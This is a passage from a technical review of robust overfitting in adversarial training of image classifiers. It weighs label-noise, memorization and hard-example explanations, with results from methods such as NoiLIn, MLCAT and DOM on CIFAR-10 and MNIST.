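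Dong, Liu and Shang trained for much longer. With WRN-28-5 and a constant learning rate, robust test error fell, rose as in ordinary robust overfitting, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. In medium-sized networks it only fell and then rose, and in small networks it fell throughout. Researchers had seen the same patterns in ordinary training with noisy labels, so Dong, Liu and Shang regard robust overfitting as the early part of epoch-wise double descent.

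Their explanation uses the classical division of test error into bias and variance. Variance measures how much a trained model depends on the particular examples it was trained on. Label noise increases variance, because a network that fits noisy labels depends on which labels happened to be wrong. In this account, test error rises when variance grows faster than bias falls.

The second descent appeared with ResNet-18 and, later in training, with the older VGG-11. It also appeared with cyclic and cosine learning-rate schedules, but not within 1,000 epochs under a schedule that cuts the learning rate in steps, which most studies of robust overfitting use. Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that the very small learning rate late in training may delay it. They also used no weight decay in these experiments, so it remains uncertain whether robust overfitting under the standard recipe would ever reverse.

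The similarity to ordinary training suggests, but doesn't prove, that adversarial training contains label noise. Noisy labels can produce double descent, but so could anything else that raises variance.

The second descent is also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the memorization hypothesis. If the network still fits its hard examples while robust error falls again, fitting them can't be harmful in itself. The harm would have to depend on how the network fits them, for example how far the decision boundary bends around each one.

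### Does the ability to memorize predict robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting is worse with PGD-AT than with TRADES at a budget of 8/255, even though TRADES can fit random labels at that budget and PGD-AT can't. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method, and robust accuracy fell from its best to its final value by an average of 7.7 points with PGD-AT and 2.8 with TRADES. If robust overfitting came from a general ability to memorize under attack, TRADES should show more of it. The table includes these results and those of Rice and colleagues, all for robust accuracy under PGD.

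| Experiment | Budget | Gap for PGD-AT, in points | Gap for TRADES, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua team, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, $\ell_\infty$ | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| Tsinghua team, SVHN | 8/255, $\ell_\infty$ | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, $\ell_\infty$ | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Tsinghua team, CIFAR-10 | 128/255, $\ell_2$ | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 128/255, $\ell_2$ | 2.7 | 4.6 |

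The difference at 8/255 also appears under AutoAttack, so a weak attack doesn't explain it. On CIFAR-10, the Tsinghua team measured AutoAttack gaps of 6.2 points for PGD-AT and 2.1 for TRADES, and Dong, Liu and Shang measured 5.9 and 3.0.

Under the $\ell_2$ threat model, TRADES has the larger gap. The result from Rice's team is hard to interpret, because natural test error in their TRADES run also rose from 15.7% to 33.9%, which suggests a wider failure of training. The Tsinghua team's TRADES run had stable natural accuracy and still showed the reversal. The order of the two methods therefore depends on the threat model, although the Tsinghua team found that TRADES fits random labels and PGD-AT doesn't under both. (Their $\ell_2$ experiment with random labels used a budget of 1.0, about twice the one in the table.)

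PGD-AT by itself shows the same mismatch. It can fit random labels only at very small perturbation budgets, where robust overfitting is weak or absent, and it overfits most at budgets where it can't fit random labels.

These comparisons don't refute the one-hot hypothesis, which requires a network to memorize only a minority of hard examples after learning the patterns in the rest. PGD-AT can do that, since it can fit nearly all its training images under attack when the labels are true. When all 50,000 labels are random, PGD-AT fails early in training, whereas robust overfitting comes late.

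The hypothesis may predict the smaller gap for TRADES at 8/255, but the same reasoning fails for $\ell_2$ attacks, where TRADES overfits more. TRADES applies the one-hot label only to the unchanged image. Its target for the adversarial example is the network's own prediction, which can be soft. If one-hot labels are harmful mainly as targets for adversarial examples, TRADES should overfit less under both kinds of attack.

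### Is it the memorizing or the wrong label?

Both teams reduced robust overfitting by replacing or softening one-hot labels. That result can't identify the cause, because a softer target also makes the network less confident and less prone to memorize. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds no unified view of why smoothed labels help. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) describes the ideas behind such methods as diverse and sometimes contradictory. For example, one method is based on the view that one-hot labels hinder image recognition in general, and another on the view that they are noisy in adversarial training.

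A more direct test changes the labels but keeps the training method the same. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* divides the training images into a learnable set and an unlearnable set, from which the network can learn no robust pattern that generalizes to new images. The researchers randomly shuffled the unlearnable set's labels, kept the correct labels for the rest, and ran standard adversarial training.

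The network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the images with shuffled labels, so it must have memorized them. Its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the correct labels, including the decline. When the researchers instead randomized the labels of part of the learnable set, the result was very different.

This supports the view that memorizing hard examples causes robust overfitting. It fits less well with the view that the cause is a mismatch between the label and the image. With ten classes, shuffling makes about nine in ten labels wrong. If the original labels had been only somewhat inappropriate, shuffling should have greatly increased the noise and made robust overfitting worse. Robust overfitting did not get worse, so either the original labels already gave the network almost no useful information about these images, or the amount of label noise on them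 has little effect. The earlier experiment that gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, and found no change in final robustness, supports the same conclusion.

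## Does robust overfitting need noisy labels?

Robust overfitting can occur without noisy labels. It occurs in simple classifiers trained on data with no noise, and in deep networks it shrinks when researchers flip some labels at random in every epoch. Wrong labels can still damage robustness when a network memorizes them, but they are probably not the main cause of robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

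"Label noise" can mean two things. A label is wrong if it doesn't fit the unchanged image, for example when a dataset lists a cat as a dog. A label is mismatched if it fits the unchanged image but not the image after an attack, which is what Dong, Liu and Shang mean by label noise.

### How wrong labels make a network easier to attack

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that fitting wrong labels can make a network less robust even when it still classifies new images well. They made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to either a single MNIST image of a 0 or a single image of a 1. They flipped some of the labels, trained a small network without adversarial training, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 64/255.

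When the pixel noise was weak, the examples of each digit were almost identical, so the network couldn't fit the flipped labels. Both its test error and its error under attack stayed low. When the pixel noise was strong, the network could tell the examples apart and memorize their labels. Over a range of flip rates, its test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack also rose much faster than test error as the share of random labels increased.

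The team proved that this must happen when images lie close together. Suppose that all images fall into $k$ small balls of radius $\rho$, each with an equal share of the images and only one true class. Someone flips each training label with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples is at least

$$\frac{k}{\eta}\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability $1 - \delta$ an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$ can fool any classifier that fits every training label, on every new image. With that many examples, each ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled one, and the attacker only has to move a new image onto it. For 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and $\delta = 0.05$, about 76,000 examples are enough.

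But neighbouring CIFAR-10 images are usually about 120 levels apart, so an attacker limited to 8 levels can rarely reach a mislabelled one. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about dense balls, but by their rough estimate, their more general theorem would need $10^{784}$ training images to explain the vulnerability that Sanyal's team had measured on MNIST with 50,000.

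Paleka and Sanyal also proved that no theorem can give a much stronger bound without further assumptions. For some data, a classifier exists that fits exponentially many noisy labels and is still robust on almost all new inputs. Real networks must therefore fit wrong labels in a more damaging way than necessary, perhaps by changing their predictions far beyond the area around the mislabelled image. In their experiments, human labelling mistakes harmed robustness less than uniformly random labels at the same rate.

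### Does adversarial training memorize wrong labels?

These results concern ordinary training. For wrong labels to cause robust overfitting, a network would also have to memorize them during adversarial training, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Sanyal and colleagues found several plainly wrong labels among the training images that PGD-AT and TRADES networks misclassified, in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary training had fitted all of these labels. But they searched only among the misclassified images, so their result doesn't show how many other wrong labels the PGD-AT and TRADES networks did fit.

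In another of their experiments, they assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. Ordinary training fitted all of these labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. But about 8,100 of the random labels were wrong (a tenth are right by chance), so the network avoided only about an eighth of the wrong labels and fitted the rest.

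The paper also reports how natural accuracy falls as the training attack gets stronger, using ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacks bounded in L2 norm.

| Natural accuracy on | Ordinary training | Training budget 0.25 | Training budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |
| Test images | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |

At a budget of 1.0, the network misclassifies about 7,000 training images, surely far more than the number of wrong labels in CIFAR-10. Sanyal's team argues that many of these images are rare but correctly labelled, such as an unusual kind of cat, and that a network can't distinguish them from mislabelled ones. If the test set contains similar rare images, failing to learn them also lowers test accuracy. The team supports this argument by showing that the misclassified training images had higher memorization scores than average. However, training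 and test accuracy both fell by about 14 points, which would also happen if strong attacks made images of every kind harder to fit.

*Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains why adversarial training might resist wrong labels. An ordinary network can fit a mislabelled image by changing its prediction in a tiny region around it. Under adversarial training, the boxes of allowed perturbations around correctly labelled neighbours leave little room for such a region. In a two-dimensional example, these regions shrank with more PGD steps in training and disappeared with four.

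The team then gave wrong labels to 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. By epoch 100, ordinary training had fitted the wrong labels as well as the correct ones. Under adversarial training, accuracy on the wrongly labelled images rose more slowly and was still well below accuracy on the others. The network's predictions for wrongly labelled images also took few PGD steps to change, which helped to identify them. However, predictions for rare, correctly labelled images took few steps too, so the number of steps can't reliably separate the two.

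Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting in adversarial training, but they looked at natural test accuracy, which usually doesn't fall during robust overfitting. In the Tsinghua team's experiments with partly random labels, test accuracy peaked and then fell as networks fit the wrong labels. Training length probably explains some of the difference, because Zhu's runs ended while the networks were still learning the wrong labels.

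Whether adversarial training fits a wrong label may also depend on the image. In the experiment with shuffled labels on unlearnable images, it fitted nearly all of the wrong labels. A wrong label on a typical cat image conflicts with the labels of thousands of other cats, but an image that resembles no other creates very little conflict.

### Robust overfitting in noise-free data

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that robust overfitting can occur without noise, at least in linear models. They compared interpolation, which fits the training data perfectly, with ridge regularization, which prevents a perfect fit by adding a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ on the size of the weights $\theta$.

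Their simplest case is linear regression with more input dimensions $d$ than training examples $n$. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the correct output is exactly $\theta^\star \cdot x$ for some true weights $\theta^\star$ of length 1. An attacker can move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$, but only in directions that leave $\theta^\star \cdot x$ unchanged. The training outputs are therefore all correct, and they stay correct when the inputs are attacked.

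The learned weights can err in two ways. Let $a$ be their error along the direction of $\theta^\star$, and let $b$ be the length of the part at right angles to it, which ought to be zero. The expected squared error under attack is

$$a^2 + (1 + \epsilon^2)\,b^2 + \epsilon\sqrt{8/\pi}\; b\,\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

Without an attack, this is $a^2 + b^2$, so both errors matter equally. An attack makes $b$ matter more, because the attacker can exploit any weight in the irrelevant directions. Ridge regularization reduces $b$ faster than it increases $a$, so some regularization improves robustness even though it doesn't improve ordinary accuracy.

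When $d = 2n$, the smallest weights that interpolate the noiseless data have $a^2 = b^2 = 0.25$. The formula then gives an ordinary error of 0.50 and an error of about 0.77 under an attack with $\epsilon = 0.4$. Multiplying all the weights by 0.75, a cruder change than ridge regularization, makes the model fit the training data less well and raises its ordinary error to 0.53, but lowers its error under attack to 0.73.

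The team found the same effect in linear classifiers, which, unlike the regression models, were adversarially trained. They used 1,000 training examples with up to thousands of input values each, and the sign of the first value alone determined the label. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, an attacker can push the first value across zero in about 8% of the examples, which makes their labels mismatched. The team then repeated the training with attacks that could not change the first value, so no labels were mismatched. Robustness was about the same, and interpolation was again worse than ridge regularization, so mismatched labels do not cause robust overfitting in this model.

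The likely reason is that interpolation depends too much on the examples closest to the boundary. If training continues without regularization, the classifier ends up maximizing its smallest margin, the distance by which it correctly classifies its hardest training example. An example whose first value is barely above zero has a small margin under the true rule. The classifier can increase this margin only by putting weight on irrelevant values that happen to help with that example, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can exploit all of those weights at once. Regularization instead favours a large average margin, which leaves little weight on most irrelevant values. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture this explanation, and their simulations support it.

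Defenders of the noise account can reply that deep networks are not linear models. The team acknowledges that its proofs rely on an exact formula for the worst attack, which deep networks don't have. Adversarially trained linear classifiers showed almost no robust overfitting under attacks limited in Euclidean size, but ResNet-18 networks lose about 3 points of robust accuracy under such attacks when trained with PGD-AT and about 4 with TRADES, so something else must contribute to their overfitting.

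*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that earlier theoretical results about particular interpolating models don't rule out other models that fit the data perfectly and are more robust.

The team did find a similar effect in networks with one hidden layer. They trained these networks to distinguish 1s from 3s in MNIST, after removing every image that had taken a test network more than 100 epochs to fit. Robust test accuracy still ended clearly below its best value. This makes wrong or ambiguous labels an unlikely cause, though the networks were much smaller than a ResNet and the task much easier than CIFAR-10.

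Given this reply, it is still possible to claim that label noise contributes to robust overfitting in deep networks, but not that robust overfitting requires it. The linear result is also compatible with a version of the one-hot hypothesis. Training can make the classifier too confident on examples near a class boundary, even when their labels are correct, and this can make it less robust elsewhere.

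### Can adding wrong labels reduce robust overfitting?

Donhauser and colleagues also trained their linear classifiers with some of the labels flipped. A moderate number of wrong labels made the unregularized classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit every example with a margin. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better.

*NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a training method for deep networks. Jingfeng Zhang also worked on the study with Zhu. Before each epoch, NoiLIn randomly flips a share $\eta$ of the correct training labels, then runs PGD-AT or TRADES as usual. The next epoch starts again from the correct labels and flips a new random selection.

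The share $\eta$ starts at 5%. After each epoch, the method measures robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images, sums it over a sliding window of about ten epochs, and compares the sum with the one from the previous epoch. If the sum has fallen, $\eta$ increases by a tenth of its value for PGD-AT, up to 60%, and by a twentieth for TRADES, up to 40%. The method therefore adds more noise when robust overfitting begins.

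Zhang's team tested flipped labels in the attack, in the training targets, and in both. Using them only in the attack made networks less robust, because an attack computed with the wrong label tends to move the image deeper into its true class. Using them only as training targets reduced robust overfitting, and using them in both worked about as well or slightly better. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

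| Network and method | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT | 48.09% | 43.30% | 4.79 |
| ResNet-18, PGD-AT with NoiLIn | 48.74% | 47.93% | 0.81 |
| WRN-32-10, PGD-AT | 51.06% | 45.29% | 5.77 |
| WRN-32-10, PGD-AT with NoiLIn | 52.50% | 50.62% | 1.88 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 52.54% | 47.95% | 4.59 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES with NoiLIn | 53.14% | 50.16% | 2.98 |

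NoiLIn mostly helps the final networks, while the best checkpoints improve by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. In all three comparisons, the final NoiLIn network is slightly less robust than the plain method's best checkpoint, so stopping the plain method early would recover about as much robustness. Still, if wrong labels by themselves caused robust overfitting, flipping up to 60% of the labels should have made it much worse.

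A defender could reply that the random flips really act as soft labels. Suppose that a flipped label is equally likely to be any of the other $C - 1$ classes. For a fixed adversarial example, the average loss over many epochs is

$$(1 - \eta)\big(-\ln f_y\big) + \frac{\eta}{C - 1}\sum_{j \ne y}\big(-\ln f_j\big),$$

where $f_j$ is the probability that the network gives class $j$. This is exactly the cross-entropy loss for a soft label that gives the correct class probability $1 - \eta$. Even at $\eta = 0.6$, the correct class has probability 0.4 and each of the other nine has about 0.07. On this view, NoiLIn corrects one-hot labels that were too confident, so its success supports the noise account.

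Softening explains only part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains on this soft label directly, and changed its strength on NoiLIn's schedule. The ResNet-18 gap was 3.45 points, which is better than 4.79 but far from 0.81. The average target was the same, so much of the benefit seems to come from the changing labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving the same image different labels makes the training data more diverse, but acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the method works.

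Memorization is a simpler explanation. A network can memorize a wrong label that stays the same for 100 epochs, but not one that changes at random before the network has fitted it. The flips also interrupt memorization of the original label, particularly for hard images, which have no shared pattern to help the network recover it. NoiLIn is therefore strong evidence against the view that label noise in itself causes robust overfitting, but it fits well with the view that memorizing hard examples does. NoiLIn also improved PGD-AT when the training set already contained fixed wrong labels, at every noise rate tested, up to 50%.

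## Which training examples cause robust overfitting?

Robust overfitting probably comes mostly from training images that the network fits late, after it has learned the easier ones. Some researchers blame hard examples, on which the network has a large loss for most of training, while others blame examples on which its loss is small. Both descriptions can fit the same image, because a hard image has a small loss once the network has memorized it.

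### Training on only easy or only hard images

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked training images by difficulty in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They averaged each image's adversarial loss over a whole training run. An image's score is the share of images with a higher average loss, so it is near 0 for the hardest images and near 1 for the easiest.

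The score depends mainly on the image and the attack, and much less on the network, which agrees with the high Kendall coefficients the Tsinghua team found. An image's score changed by an average of 0.09 between repeated PGD runs and 0.17 between PGD and ordinary training. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. An image can therefore be much harder under attack than its difficulty in ordinary training would suggest.

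The team then trained ResNet-18 with PGD-AT on class-balanced subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust overfitting appeared as usual with random images, but robust test accuracy did not fall with the 10,000 easiest. Chengyu Dong's team got a similar result with the images that adversarially trained networks classified most confidently.

When a network was trained adversarially on only the 10,000 hardest images, its robust test accuracy never rose clearly above the 10% expected from guessing. Other learning rates, the Adam optimizer and a run of 600 epochs did not help. Ordinary training on the images that were hardest under ordinary training still gave useful test accuracy, so the failure is specific to training under a strong attack. The network never became robust, so it could not lose robustness later in training, although Liu and colleagues call the result more severe overfitting. The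 experiment shows that a network learns little robustness from hard images alone, but not that hard images destroy robustness learned from other images.

The team therefore also trained on all 50,000 images and tracked the loss on ten groups of increasing difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss on the hardest groups fell fastest, and robust test error rose over the same period. This timing fits the view that hard images cause robust overfitting, but many other things also change after the learning rate drops.

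Hard images are also useful early in training. When the team enlarged the training set step by step, starting with the easiest images, the best checkpoint kept improving, but the final network did not always. Deleting the hard images before training would therefore discard useful information.

More direct evidence comes from changing the loss. The team weighted each image by the probability the network gave its correct class under attack, so hard images counted less. In a fast form of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, this reduced robust overfitting and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.48% to 46.15%.

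### A theory of hard examples

Liu and colleagues analysed two-class logistic regression under attacks of Euclidean size up to $\epsilon$. Inputs in one class scatter around $r\eta$ and those in the other around $-r\eta$, where $\eta$ is a unit vector. A small $r$ puts the classes close together and makes the examples hard. The test data mix several values $r_k$ in proportions $p_k$, while all training examples share one value $r_l$.

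With many more input dimensions than examples, the expected robust test error is

$$\mathcal{R}(r_l, \epsilon) = \sum_k p_k\, \Phi\big(r_k\, g(r_l) - \epsilon\big).$$

Here $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $u$, and $g(r_l)$ is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and $\eta$. When the training examples are harder, random variation in the inputs hides more of the true direction, so $g$ is smaller and the error is larger.

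An attack increases the effect of this difference on test error. Suppose all test examples have $r = 2$, and easy training data give $g = 0.9$ while hard data give $g = 0.5$. Without an attack, the test errors are 3.6% and 15.9%, a difference of about 12 points. Under an attack with $\epsilon = 0.5$, they are 9.7% and 30.9%, a difference of about 21 points.

The theorem compares two separate training sets, one easy and one hard. But robust overfitting happens within a single training run on mixed data, and the theorem doesn't show that adding hard examples to easy ones makes a classifier less robust. The theorem also covers only Euclidean attacks, under which Donhauser's linear classifiers barely overfitted.

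A second theorem extends Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness to adversarial training. It gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant that grows with

$$\gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is again the label variance, $h$ measures how far an attack can move the network's output, and $C$ is the mean squared error on the adversarial training examples. As training continues, $C$ falls and the bound rises. But "hard" now means that the label is noisy, whereas in the experiments it meant that the average loss was high. A rare but correctly labelled cat is hard only in the second sense.

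To check this prediction, the team estimated upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of ResNet-18 networks at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The bounds were about 145,000 after training on the easiest images and 5.7 million after training on the hardest. The difference is in the predicted direction, though an upper bound can be far above the true constant.

### Atypical images

A hard image may be ambiguous, mislabelled or just unusual. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, studied unusual images in CIFAR-100, which contains few wrong labels. They called a training image atypical if its memorization score (how much training on the image improves accuracy on it) was above 0.15 in ordinary training. About 40% of the training images met this threshold.

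To find matching test images, the team measured how much accuracy on each test image dropped when they left a particular atypical image out of training. Ordinary networks classify these test images correctly only if they memorize the matching atypical images.

Under PGD-AT, memorizing atypical training images brought only part of this benefit. Natural accuracy on the atypical test images gradually rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training, even though the larger network fitted almost all the atypical training images under attack. One or two training images of a rare kind of bird may be enough for a network to recognize another such bird, but only when the image isn't attacked.

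Memorizing atypical images also harmed performance on typical ones. ResNet-18 finished with 92% natural and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images when trained without atypical images, but 85% and 44% when trained with all of them. Extra training data usually helps, so this drop is good evidence that the atypical images caused harm. They did not cause this harm in ordinary training.

The team's other results suggest that robust overfitting mainly affects typical test images. The team compared the PGD-AT checkpoint that had the highest robust accuracy with a later one that had the highest natural accuracy. From the first checkpoint to the second, robust accuracy fell from 59.0% to 51.0% on typical test images and rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.3%, on atypical ones.

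Xu and colleagues suggest that the most harmful images resemble another class. A plate that looks like an apple, for example, can teach the network to label apple-like features "plate". As evidence, they report that the average "cosine distance" between features of different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the atypical images. However, the formula they give is for cosine similarity, and a fall in similarity would mean that the classes had moved apart.

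Benign adversarial training (BAT), a proposed remedy, reduces the weight of an atypical image that the network misclassifies under attack. The new weight is $e^{-\alpha q}$, where $q$ is the highest probability the network gives to a wrong class. If $q = 0.8$, the weight is 0.45 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.20 at $\alpha = 2$. BAT also adds a loss that keeps typical images of different classes apart in the network's feature space.

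With $\alpha = 2$, BAT reached 27.4% robust accuracy under PGD, the same as PGD-AT's best checkpoint, and raised natural accuracy from 56.9% to 59.3%. BAT therefore prevents most of the late decline but doesn't make the network more robust than early stopping does. Atypical images are only part of the cause, since robust accuracy on typical test images still fell slightly when the training set contained no atypical images.

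### Removing images with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. Nearly all the training images had a small loss at small budgets, where robust overfitting did not occur, while at large budgets many images had a small loss and many had a large one.

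Either small-loss or large-loss images might cause robust overfitting, so the team tested each group at a budget of 8/255 by leaving out of the weight updates images whose current adversarial loss put them in that group. Leaving out small-loss images from the start of training eliminated robust overfitting, but leaving out large-loss images from about epoch 100 onward did not.

The two tests started at different times, because removing large-loss images early would have made training unstable. They also affected the network differently. An image removed for its small loss returns to training once its loss rises again, so removing small-loss images stops training from pushing the loss on any image, easy or hard, below a certain level.

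The team then separated images whose loss was already small before epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped, from those whose loss became small afterwards. The second group caused most of the robust overfitting. This result is much closer to the one on hard images, because the network had not fitted the second group during the first half of training.

Yu and colleagues explain the harm differently. They argue that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak for some images, and that training on these weakened adversarial examples reduces robustness. But the attack is also weak against images that the network fitted early, and those images did much less harm, so a weak attack alone doesn't explain why late fitting is worse.

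### MLCAT

Removing images also shrinks the training set, so the team developed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT). It trains normally on images with a loss above a threshold and raises the loss on the rest. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.22 for the correct class, so the "small-loss" images include many that the network is still unsure about.

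One version, loss scaling, multiplies each small loss by the factor that raises it to 1.5. The factor is held constant when gradients are computed, so it multiplies them too. If the correct class has probability 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the factor is about 149. The gradient with respect to that class's score grows in size from 0.01 to about 1.5. Such large updates overshoot and keep the network from settling into a close fit.

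The other version, weight perturbation, first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the total loss on the small-loss images. It then computes the loss on those images at the shifted weights and uses that loss in the update. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 at 8/255. The table also includes adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an older method that shifts the weights to increase the loss on all the images in a batch.

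| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |
| AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% |

Loss scaling seems to remove robust overfitting completely under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack the network is far less robust than one trained with plain PGD-AT. The gap between its best and final accuracy is small partly because the network never becomes very robust. Yu and colleagues included this version only to test their explanation, but a fall to 28% makes it a poor test.

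The weight-perturbation version works under AutoAttack, but adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) achieves most of the same gain without singling out small-loss images. Most of the benefit must therefore come from perturbing the weights, so this version's success is only weak evidence about which images cause robust overfitting.

It also changes how the network fits the whole training set. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that after 200 epochs of MLCAT with weight perturbation, the average probability of the correct class on training data was about 0.4, and only 20% of the training examples had a loss below 0.5.

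The failure of loss scaling also weakens an argument for blaming hard images. Liu and colleagues point to GAIRAT, which gives more weight to images that PGD can fool in few steps. GAIRAT looked robust until other researchers tested it with stronger attacks, and Liu's team treats this as a sign that emphasizing hard images is a mistake. But loss scaling emphasizes easy images and fails in the same way. Either kind of uneven weighting may make a network harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust.

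### Over-memorization

Lin, Han and colleagues, several of whom had worked on MLCAT, extended the small-loss account to ordinary training and single-step adversarial training in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023). They use "over-memorization" to mean that a network suddenly becomes very confident about certain training images and stays confident even after those images are removed from the training set.

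In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the share of images with a loss below 0.2 jumped by 20% soon after the learning rate dropped. The team then removed different groups of these images and continued training:

| Images removed after the learning rate dropped | Final test error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.84% |
| All high-confidence images | 4.63% |
| Only those with high confidence before the drop | 5.57% |
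| Only those that gained high confidence afterwards | 4.42% |

The images that became high-confidence late in training were again the harmful ones. Removing them raised the loss on them by only about 0.01, so the network still fit them almost as well. The effect on test error was also small, about 0.4 points.

In adversarial training, about 90% of the images with the smallest natural loss were also among those with the smallest adversarial loss. The team's method, Distraction Over-Memorization (DOM), therefore identifies over-memorized images by their natural loss alone. For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, DOM starts at epoch 100 and uses the same loss threshold of 1.5 as MLCAT. One version removes the images below the threshold, while the other augments them, repeating the augmentation if their loss is still too small. The results are averages over three runs with ResNet-18.

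| Method | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | AutoAttack gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 45.16% | 48.02% | 42.70% | 5.32 |
| DOM, removal | 52.52% | 42.87% | 32.90% | 9.97 |
| AugMix on all images | 47.71% | 47.91% | 44.71% | 3.20 |
| DOM with AugMix | 49.31% | 47.98% | 45.51% | 2.47 |
| RandAugment on all images | 47.84% | 48.39% | 44.27% | 4.12 |
| DOM with RandAugment | 50.39% | 48.41% | 46.62% | 1.79 |

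Removing the examples appears to work when robustness is measured with PGD-20, but nearly doubles the gap when it is measured with AutoAttack. This casts doubt on the similar experiment by Yu and colleagues, who removed small-loss images but don't name the attack they used to measure robustness afterward. If they used PGD, the removal may only have appeared to prevent robust overfitting.

Lin and colleagues suggest that removing examples discards useful information. That could explain lower robustness, but not why PGD-20 overestimates it so much. The overestimate may arise because removal keeps the network's predictions spread over many classes. PGD on the cross-entropy loss would then push the input toward all the wrong classes at once, while some attacks in AutoAttack push it mainly toward the closest rival.

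The augmentation version keeps every image in training but makes the over-memorized ones harder to recognize. It does better, especially with RandAugment. The gain with AugMix is less certain because final AutoAttack figures varied by about a point between runs.

DOM also reduced catastrophic overfitting in single-step training on CIFAR-10. Final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0% to 42.53% with RandAugment, but only to 17.10% with removal. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy was still 0% when DOM used AugMix.

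Runqi Lin's 2025 thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, presents over-memorization as common to all three kinds of overfitting. Its chapter on over-memorization comes from the same paper, so it isn't independent support. The thesis also traces catastrophic overfitting to shortcuts that let a network resist single-step attacks without becoming truly robust. Over-memorization could therefore be a shared symptom with a different cause in each kind of overfitting.

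### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured the loss, and on which network.

| Images blamed | How researchers identify them | What they change | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Average adversarial loss over a whole earlier run | Train only on the easiest 10,000 | No robust overfitting |
| Atypical | Memorization score from ordinary training | Leave them out from the start | Higher final robustness on typical images |
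| Small-loss | Current adversarial loss of the network in training | Remove them from the start | No robust overfitting, attack not named |
| Over-memorized | Current natural loss of the network in training | Remove them from epoch 100 | Larger gap under AutoAttack |

Suppose the loss on one image stays at 3 for 100 epochs and then drops to 0.2 for the next 100, for an average of 1.6. The loss on a second image drops from 3 to 0.2 after 20 epochs, for an average of 0.48. A ranking by average loss puts the first image among the harder ones, but at epoch 150 both count as small-loss images. Studies that attribute robust overfitting to hard examples and studies that attribute it to small-loss examples can therefore be referring to the same image.

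Removing large-loss images from epoch 100 onward did not substantially reduce robust overfitting, which conflicts with the idea that the hardest images cause most of it. Moderately hard images could explain this result. Their loss may already be below the cut-off at epoch 100, so they would stay in training and the network would memorize them soon afterwards.

An experiment could test this by fixing the groups in advance. Researchers would train several networks with PGD-AT and record the loss on every image at each epoch. They would then choose three equally large groups with the same mix of classes: images that the networks fit before the learning rate drops, soon afterwards, and only near the end. They would train a new network up to the drop, then continue from that checkpoint several times, each time leaving out one group, or a random set of the same size, for the rest of training. For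 each run, they would use AutoAttack to measure the gap in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints.

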